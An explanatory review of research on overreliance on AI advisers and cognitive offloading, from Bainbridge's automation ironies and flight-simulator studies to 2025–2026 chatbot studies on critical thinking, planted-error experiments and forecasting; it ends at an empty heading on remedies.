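# Overreliance on AI advisers and cognitive offloading: what the studies show

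## What overreliance means, and what automation research found before chatbots

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when that output is wrong. Psychologists and engineers raised this worry about autopilots, power networks and industrial plants decades before chatbots existed. It now applies to any AI adviser, meaning a system that supplies an answer, forecast or recommendation while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include a system that shows a radiologist a suggested diagnosis beside a scan, and a chatbot that a student asks to check a proof.

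Arguments about AI advisers tend to confuse whether people accept bad advice with whether people who have relied on an adviser for a while do worse once it is gone. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone who checks every output and catches every mistake might still forget how to do the work from scratch. Researchers can test whether people accept bad advice in a single session with planted errors, but to test for lost skill they have to take the adviser away and measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without AI.

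The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting an adviser's output when it is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who worked in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), called roughly this pair "misuse" and "disuse", and they blamed disuse largely on false alarms. Two other terms describe effects on lasting ability. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, and missed learning is the failure to gain a skill because the AI did the practice. A researcher studying deskilling needs to know how good people were beforehand, while one studying missed learning would naturally use beginners who practised without the AI as the comparison.

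Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined cognitive offloading as using physical action to change how much information a person must process for a task, which makes the task less demanding. Their examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Asking an AI is only loosely a physical action, but researchers already apply the term to tools in general, and Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, still start from the 2016 definition. The definition doesn't imply that offloading is harmful. In the experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people performed better while they offloaded but remembered less afterwards. People also choose when to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and Risko and Gilbert warned that those judgments may be mistaken, in key points that Neuroscience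 News reprinted in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

### Reliance and overreliance in numbers

Here is an invented example. A user works through 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI adviser that is right in 80 of them.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The user accepts 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 75%, and rejects 4 of its 80 right answers, an underreliance rate of 5%. In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so the user scores 76 + 5 = 81, one better than the AI alone. This user therefore follows three in four of the AI's mistakes and still outperforms it.

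Plain reliance, the share of all answers followed, is 91% here, but it is a poor measure of how well a user chooses which answers to follow. A second invented user also follows 91 answers, 72 right and 19 wrong, and scores 73.

More generally, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, underreliance is *u* and overreliance is *o*, the user's score is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). The user scores higher than the AI only when the errors caught, (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), outnumber the correct answers rejected, *au*. If the first user's habits stay the same but the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the user scores 91.5%, which is 3.5 points below the AI. So a user with the same 75% overreliance can do better or worse than the AI. The table also leaves out what the user would have scored alone. If that is 65%, the AI helped a great deal, and if it is 90%, the user would have done better without it. None of these numbers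 measures how well the user will do next year without the AI.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The classic statement of the worry about lasting ability is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a brief paper about industrial control rooms. The paper describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

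Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and keeping that skill takes practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. After months of watching the automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Bainbridge argued that knowledge also depends on use, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often and learn which strategies work only by trying them and seeing the result. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so "the operator needs to be more rather than less skilled" than average.

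Besides this deskilling, Bainbridge foresaw missed learning. The automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, who had skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation well. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the job, it is hard to see what standard the human should use to judge the computer's decisions. She also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

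Her brief remarks on advice are the most relevant to AI advisers. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". She recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the largest investment in operator training.

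Bainbridge ran no experiment. Her case is strongest for physical control, where she could cite studies of operators. Her argument about thinking relies more on general facts about memory (she asks the reader to recall a school subject they passed and never revisited). Her case gives good reason to expect deskilling, but it doesn't indicate how large or how fast the loss would be.

### The flight-simulator experiments

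Laboratory work in the following years dealt mostly with the other question, whether people catch a machine's mistakes as they happen. Some of it studied automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

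People using automation with constant reliability caught 33% of the failures, compared with 82% for people using automation with variable reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier run with 24 adults. The routine caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its better setting and 9 of 16 at its worse setting. People in the constant group supervised it about as badly at either setting, so the constancy of its performance seems to have hurt their supervision more than its quality did. When the experimenters shut the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group. Some of the neglect came from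 following instructions, because the experimenters had told everyone to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, though they had also warned them that the routine was not fully reliable and that they had to supervise it.

Real systems fail far less often than this. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by giving participants only one failure to catch. About half of those doing several tasks at once caught it.

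The other strand concerned automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It produces commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The best-known experiment is in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same study in full. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong directions on six more. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map in front of them were always accurate.

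Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy here, but her averages imply 59%.) When the aid gave six wrong directions, aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though a gauge in plain view contradicted the aid. They guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so they were not following it out of exaggerated faith. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

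A writer for Aviation Today, in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), thought results like these should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet despite their heavy overreliance, the aided students did better overall, much as in the invented example. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided students. By subtraction, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way however often the aid was wrong, which they probably would not, the aid would stop improving the overall score once it failed on about one event in five.

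### Attention, expertise and training

The 1993 result with a single task suggests an explanation. People have limited attention, and they give most of it to the tasks they do by hand and the rest to whatever the machine is handling. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) built their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, around this idea. Researchers had treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but the review describes them as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, with the person, the situation and the machine all contributing. Both experts and novices showed both effects. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

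In a second experiment in Skitka's report, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs under one of three kinds of instruction. Those told only that they *could* check the aid made 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those told that they *must* check it made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59, so they still followed more than two in five wrong directions. Omission errors did not fall under any instruction, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split when they published the crew study. A plausible reason is that a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to check, whereas silence gives no cue. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either error. Printing the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, roughly the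 equivalent of a chatbot's standing disclaimer, made no difference either.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Some researchers doubted that complacency explained anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel used it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. The explanation is circular if a missed alarm is the evidence for complacency and complacency is then the reason for the missed alarm. Complacency researchers had already partly conceded the point. In 1992, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues wrote that the term "remains poorly defined", and the official definition they quoted, from a manual for coding aviation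 incidents, began with "self-satisfaction", another hidden state of mind.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supported the disputed constructs, that researchers could measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and that they were falsifiable. But their defence covered situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing), mental workload and trust in automation, not complacency. The 2010 review is arguably the better answer, because experimenters can manipulate and check where a person's attention goes.

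The detection rates of 33% in one condition and 82% in another hold despite the objection, whatever the reason for them. The objection is a bigger problem for the phrase "too little monitoring", which assumes that the right amount is known. When participants are told to concentrate on something else, the right amount is unclear. Defining overreliance as the number of wrong outputs accepted avoids this problem but leaves the cause open. A person may accept a wrong answer without looking at it, after looking and failing to see the mistake, or after deciding that a check was not worth the time, and each case needs a different remedy. Hollnagel and Dekker later widened their complaint in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), arguing that their field treats variation in human performance as a defect to remove, even though most of its remedies depend on that variation. The invented example is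 a small case of this, because the user caught five errors by departing from the AI, and a user trained never to do so would have scored 80.

### From gauges to chatbots

The simulator results do not apply directly to an AI that writes answers. In Skitka's experiment, the correct information was on the same screen as the bad advice, so students could check it at a glance. Someone reading a chatbot's summary of a contract has no such display, and a proper check may take as long as reading the contract. Tan et al. also point out that monitoring gets harder when automation degrades without any signal, because people must infer the change from sparse clues while doing the task. A fluent wrong answer fits that description because it looks just like a fluent right one. Both differences suggest that people would catch fewer errors from a chatbot than the students caught from the aid.

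The findings on divided attention point the other way, because complacency appeared when people had several things to do at once. Someone who is only reading a chatbot's answer is more like the monitoring-only group, which caught nearly everything. Experiments with gauges can't show which consideration matters more, so researchers such as Shaw and Nave, who coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, have had to test it with chatbots. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to chatbots because it depends on how much practice people get and hardly at all on what the machine looks like.

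## Three views of AI and thinking, and the three studies of 2025 behind the debate

People who write about chatbots and thinking mostly hold one of three views.

One view is that reliance on AI erodes judgment, because people who leave analysis to an AI practise it less and become worse at it. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, warned of "a long-term erosion of critical thinking capabilities". According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper proposing a self-reflection tool for AI users, Dergaa and colleagues named the process "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy". Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, called it "cognitive debt", meaning lasting harm to one's own thinking that builds up through AI use.

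Another view is that mental effort moves from doing the work to checking it, and that nobody has shown a loss of ability. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, described workers who gather less information, verify more, and move from doing tasks to "stewardship" of an AI that does them. They only partly hold this view, since they also worry about skills declining. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Commentary on Kosmyna*, saw "no strong evidence" that using a chatbot harms performance itself.

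The remaining view is that the effect depends on how people use the AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Choudhuri and others of software engineering students. The students benefited when they worked on a problem themselves first, then used AI to clarify a concept or get past an obstacle. They had trouble when they used it while first learning the material, or for complex programs they didn't yet have the background to write.

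The disagreement is largely about lasting ability, and the three best-known studies provide little evidence on that. Gerlich, like Lee and colleagues, asked people about their own thinking but did not test it. Kosmyna and colleagues took the AI away from some participants, but only for one session.

### Lee et al.: workers describe their own thinking

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Each described about three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated whether six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating the result, had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

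Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The share reporting less effort ranged from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension.

The most cited result is that people who were more confident the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with one factor while the others stay fixed. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69. Since *e* to the power −0.69 is about 0.5, each extra point on the five-point confidence scale roughly halves the odds of reporting critical thinking. Odds of 1.5 become 0.75, which lowers a 60% chance to about 43%.

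Unlike confidence in the AI, confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with more reports of critical thinking. Its coefficient of +0.26 multiplies the odds by about 1.3 per point, which turns a 60% chance into about 66%. Confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output had a similar coefficient, +0.31. The statistical evidence for both is weaker than for confidence in the AI. People's opinion of the AI on the particular task mattered, while their general trust in AI made almost no difference to whether they reported critical thinking.

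That opinion may often have been correct. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew that it could, and "just never thought about it". Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's outputs were right, so the 41% of examples without critical thinking is not an overreliance rate. They note that someone who accepts a correct but mediocre answer isn't, strictly speaking, overrelying on the AI. Some participants also didn't check for reasons that had little to do with trust. A sales representative had a daily quota and no time to ponder the results, and 58 participants described trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject.

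The evidence that effort shifts toward verification comes mainly from participants' written comments. One lawyer complained that he lost valuable time checking information ChatGPT had made up to support whatever point he was making. The ratings only partly support this idea. Participants reported more effort in 16% of the ratings for evaluation, which includes quality checking, compared with 4% to 5% for each of the other five activities. But they reported less effort in 55% of the evaluation ratings, a smaller share than for the other activities.

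Participants who reported "less effort" may have thought just as hard with better support, handed some of the thinking to the AI, or thought less. Lee and colleagues noticed that people sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort in critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's answer. They also state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in the AI may lead people to stop checking its answers, but people who don't check also find few mistakes, which may make them confident.

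The phrase "atrophied and unprepared", which headlines presented as the study's finding, comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues paraphrase Bainbridge's argument that automation deprives people of practice. Their survey did not measure people's skill before or after they began using AI. In their conclusion, they warn that AI could lead to "diminished skill for independent problem-solving", but this is a prediction that their data can't test.

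### Gerlich: a strong correlation with an unclear meaning

Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruiting through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. In the corrected version of his article, people who used AI tools more also offloaded more, with a correlation of +0.72, and scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation between offloading and critical thinking was −0.75. He then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through a third variable. The total effect of AI use on critical thinking was −0.42, of which −0.25, or about 60%, ran through offloading.

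Another table in the same article gives +0.89, −0.49 and −0.48 for the same three pairs, and Gerlich does not reconcile the two sets. A correlation of −0.68 means that AI use accounts for about 46% of the variation in critical-thinking scores, while −0.49 means about 24%. Gerlich's regression, which combines AI use with seven other terms, accounts for 24.4% in total. A regression can't account for less of the variation than one of its predictors does alone, so if all these figures describe the same scores, −0.68 is too strong.

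Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), published in September, dealt with a different problem. A table of results on "deep thinking activities", such as reading books and solving puzzles, had duplicated the table on critical thinking. The *Correction* supplied a new table and stated that the conclusions were unaffected, but the new table's figures for education still match those in the critical-thinking table. Two different outcomes should not produce identical figures, so at least one of the tables is probably still mislabelled or contains the wrong data.

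A more basic problem is that Gerlich may not have tested critical thinking at all. He writes that he measured it with assessments like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people answer questions about realistic scenarios. But all eight critical-thinking items in the questionnaire in his appendix ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. The study therefore shows that heavier AI users describe themselves as less critical, which may be accurate, but it doesn't show that they do worse on a test of critical thinking.

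The wording of the questions may also inflate the correlations. In one offloading item, people report how likely they are to search for an answer online rather than work it out themselves, which is close to reporting whether they think critically. Half the critical-thinking items concern how people treat information from AI tools, so they partly measure attitudes to AI. The examples in the question about AI use are virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so it isn't specifically about chatbots.

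Even with a proper test, a single survey could not show which way the effect runs. AI use may weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike weighing evidence may turn to AI more often, and either would produce a negative correlation. The mediation analysis doesn't settle this, because Gerlich had to assume that AI use comes first, offloading second and critical thinking last.

Age could produce the correlation even if AI had no effect on critical thinking. Younger participants used AI more and rated themselves lower on critical thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in their twenties average 5 for AI use and 3 for critical thinking, people in their fifties average 2 and 5, and AI use makes no difference within either group. Pooling the two groups would still produce a negative correlation. Gerlich describes his regression as controlling for demographic variables, but it includes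 education and leaves out age. In that regression, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical-thinking scores, the reverse of what the erosion view predicts. But the AI measures overlap so much that any one coefficient is hard to interpret.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Routine AI users reported less reflection, less need for understanding and less critical thinking. But this too was a one-time survey of self-reports, and the researchers claim only associations.

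### Kosmyna et al.: essays, brain signals and one session without ChatGPT

Kosmyna and colleagues ran an experiment, which avoids some of these problems. They assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, 18 to each group. Since the researchers decided who used ChatGPT, a correlation could not arise just because less engaged people chose it. Participants stayed in the same group for the first three of four sessions, which were spread over four months. Eighteen people returned for the fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written without help used ChatGPT.

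While participants wrote, the researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp. They estimated connectivity, the strength of the statistical link between the signals at two electrodes within a given frequency band. Different patterns of connectivity suggest that brain regions are coordinating differently, but they don't directly indicate how much or how well a person is thinking.

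Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, intermediate in the search group, and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. They felt the least ownership of their essays, while the group without tools felt the most.

The results on quoting and ownership are easy to believe. People may have struggled to quote their essays simply because it is hard to quote sentences they didn't compose. Stanković and colleagues argued that the answers about ownership may likewise reflect how much of the essay each person had created. They also doubted that reciting one sentence is a good measure of learning, since it matters more whether people understood their own argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the results.

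These results describe people while they had the tool. The claim of a lasting debt depends on the fourth session, when former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta bands. According to the abstract, people who moved from no tool to ChatGPT had better recall, which would fit the idea that AI does less harm after independent effort. But the ChatGPT group didn't write an unaided essay at the start of the study, so the experiment has no baseline from which to measure a decline and can't show deskilling in the sense used earlier.

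The fourth session is even harder to interpret because participants wrote on prompts they had already seen. Stanković and colleagues noted that this familiarity could change both brain activity and behaviour. Someone who has already written an essay on a topic without help should remember more when writing on it again, whatever the tool. A comparison group that kept the same tool and wrote on a familiar prompt would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of switching. Stanković and colleagues also found that the preprint contradicts itself about which group did better at quoting in this session. The results section reports an advantage for people who had switched away from ChatGPT, but the discussion reports one for those who had switched to it.

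Their main objection was the sample size. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even the more common 80% would require about 100 participants, nearly twice the actual number. A small study can detect a large effect, so the sample size alone doesn't refute the findings. But it makes them less reliable and the size of any effect easy to overestimate, especially in a session with only 18 people.

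Another problem is that the EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 separate statistical tests. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 positive results by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues reported correcting for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which comparisons were corrected or how strict the correction was.

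They also disputed what the connectivity results mean. A "significant connection" in the study was a link between two electrodes that was reliably stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The ranking of the groups was also less consistent than the abstract suggests, because the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands. Weaker connectivity might also come from a different writing strategy, shifts in attention or low motivation.

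People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tool, which is perhaps the best evidence against a general theory of cognitive debt. If handing work to a tool creates the debt, the search group should have had some trouble. The result fits a narrower claim, that people remember less of a text when something else writes it for them.

Kosmyna and colleagues were more cautious than much of the coverage. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website they call the findings preliminary, and they list limits that include the small sample from a few nearby institutions and the use of a single chatbot. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or to use words such as "harm" and "brain damage". Asked about the long-term effects of habitual use, Kosmyna said, "We don't have any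 of these answers in this paper", in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

Evangelista (2026) argued in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical. Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a revised version or a reply to Stanković and colleagues. In September 2026, *PAUSE* still listed the study as a preprint.

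## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) recorded whether people accepted wrong answers from a chatbot whose accuracy was secretly controlled by the researchers. None of the three 2025 studies recorded this, so they can't show whether people follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance, and collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people.

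The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, people must work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded questions, since many people have seen the originals. A chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People could ignore the chat, and they always typed the final answer themselves.

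In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 people could use a chatbot, and they got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

That 80% includes mistakes people would have made without the chatbot. People without AI got more than half of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the tempting answer. Someone who had already thought "ten cents" before reading it in the chat still counts as following the AI. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares chatbot users with similar people who had no chatbot.

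Shaw and Nave interpret the results as cognitive surrender, which means adopting the chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, but a person's final answer doesn't show how much they scrutinized the chatbot's. The 73.2% is therefore a rate of overreliance, and the share of it that is surrender is unknown.

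The chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence in the first experiment was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. On the one question that each person answered without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried people did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). But when the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points less than people with unlimited time.

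Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed the chatbot. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, had odds about three quarters lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, confidence in the AI on the specific task mattered more than general trust.

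### When following the AI is reasonable

People in these experiments had no reason to expect planted errors. If a chatbot is usually right about short puzzles, following it is sensible, even though doing so will sometimes lead to mistakes. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which interviews them, adds that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

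Their own figures show how accurate the AI has to be. They round the effects in the first experiment to a gain of 25 points when the AI is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, access to it breaks even when

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 15/40 = 37.5%.

With the unrounded figures, the threshold is 36.2%, so access to the chatbot can raise average accuracy even if the chatbot is wrong more often than it is right. In the experiment, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without it.

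This calculation assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the AI is. They may not, since steady automation made people worse at catching failures in the flight-simulator experiments. But the conclusion still mostly holds, because someone who follows every answer gets the AI's score. They gain whenever the AI is more accurate than they would be alone, which in this experiment means above 45.8%.

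It also assumes that the AI's errors fall on the same kinds of question as its right answers. Shaw and Nave guaranteed this by planting errors at random. A real adviser may be wrong mostly about things its user knows well, such as a recent change at the user's workplace, and the user's accuracy on those questions could then fall by more than 15 points.

The most important assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. If each error the AI causes is *k* times as harmful as each error it prevents, the accuracy threshold becomes 15*k*/(25 + 15*k*), which is 86% when *k* is 10. Over 100 questions, an AI that is right 95% of the time prevents about 24 errors and causes fewer than one, so access to it does harm overall only if a caused error is more than about 32 times as harmful as a prevented one. That is possible if the prevented errors are slips in routine arithmetic and the caused one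 is a wrong drug dose.

People already rely on chatbots for voting information, and some errors can do harm, as McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives error rates from a study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. In an October sample from seven AI services, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of inaccurate or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

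The 37.5% threshold comes from people who got fewer than half of a set of trick questions right on their own. A voter can look up a deadline on the election office's website, which is far more reliable than those people's unaided answers. Relying instead on a chatbot that is wrong one time in three probably lowers the voter's accuracy, even though the chatbot's accuracy is well above the threshold. A voter who misses the deadline usually can't fix the mistake.

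### Forecasts, which nobody can check in time

Unlike an answer to an arithmetic problem, a forecast can't be checked until the event. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

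People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the deliberately flawed one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between those two groups was not statistically reliable, even though the flawed assistant was further from the truth on all six questions when the researchers put them directly to both assistants. Its forecast for the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

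Much of this puzzling result comes from a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Some people may have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which is a much smaller number, while the flawed assistant's users happened to give much higher answers. Without that question, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the data, so this explanation is plausible but still needs a new test.

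Schoenegger and colleagues' results for groups are more worrying. Taking a group's median (middle) forecast partly cancels out individual errors, but not errors that many members share. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts of people with the flawed assistant had an average error of 0.28 on the study's scale, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for people with the good assistant. So the flawed assistant made individuals more accurate on average but the group's median less accurate, perhaps because it discouraged wild guesses while pulling many people in the same wrong direction. Over all six questions, however, people with the flawed assistant had the most accurate medians, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about groups.

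Schoenegger and colleagues did not report how often people adopted the assistant's number, so their study doesn't give an overreliance rate. It also doesn't compare having an AI with having none. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment did not isolate the reason for the gain.

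*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found none. These forecasters are experienced and have incentives to be accurate, so the finding may not extend to ordinary users. The researchers also didn't control who used AI, and recommend a randomized experiment.

### Reliance over a longer task

Shaw and Nave could count overreliance because each question had one AI answer to follow or reject. But a programmer who works with an AI all afternoon accepts some suggestions, rewrites others and asks for more. For work like this, *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of the work that the AI saved. Software records keystrokes and screenshots and divides the session into steps. A language model then estimates how many steps an average person would have needed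 to do each AI-assisted part alone. If the session took *n* steps and would have taken an estimated *m* without AI, the score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*. Someone who needed 12 steps for work that would have taken 20 without AI has a score of 0.4.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 developers who built web applications with AI tools. Half had one hour and half had four. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also kept a larger fraction of the AI-written code, about 15% against 5%, but in such a small study that difference could be chance. The test depends on the assumption that time pressure increases reliance, which may not always hold, since Shaw and Nave's hurried participants did not consult the chatbot more.

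The offloading score doesn't measure whether the AI's output was right, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore also asked the developers questions about the programs they had just built. Developers with higher scores generally understood their programs less well. Some with fairly high scores still understood their programs well, and they tended to have used the AI to learn about unfamiliar coding tasks. This supports the view that the effect depends on how people use the AI, though the researchers did not assign anyone to use it in a particular way.

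Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, measured how using AI affected the time and effort that simple tasks took. Most conversations with the AI were a single exchange, so the results are more useful for understanding why people consult an AI at all. Some of the 1,237 participants predicted how long tasks such as naming ten Olympic medalists would take, and others did the tasks. The predictions were accurate for tasks done without AI, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. On average, the AI saved no time, but it made the work feel easier by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. On one logic problem, people expected the AI to save more than two minutes, but using it added nearly two because its answers were long and hard to follow.

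### Remedies and what they cost

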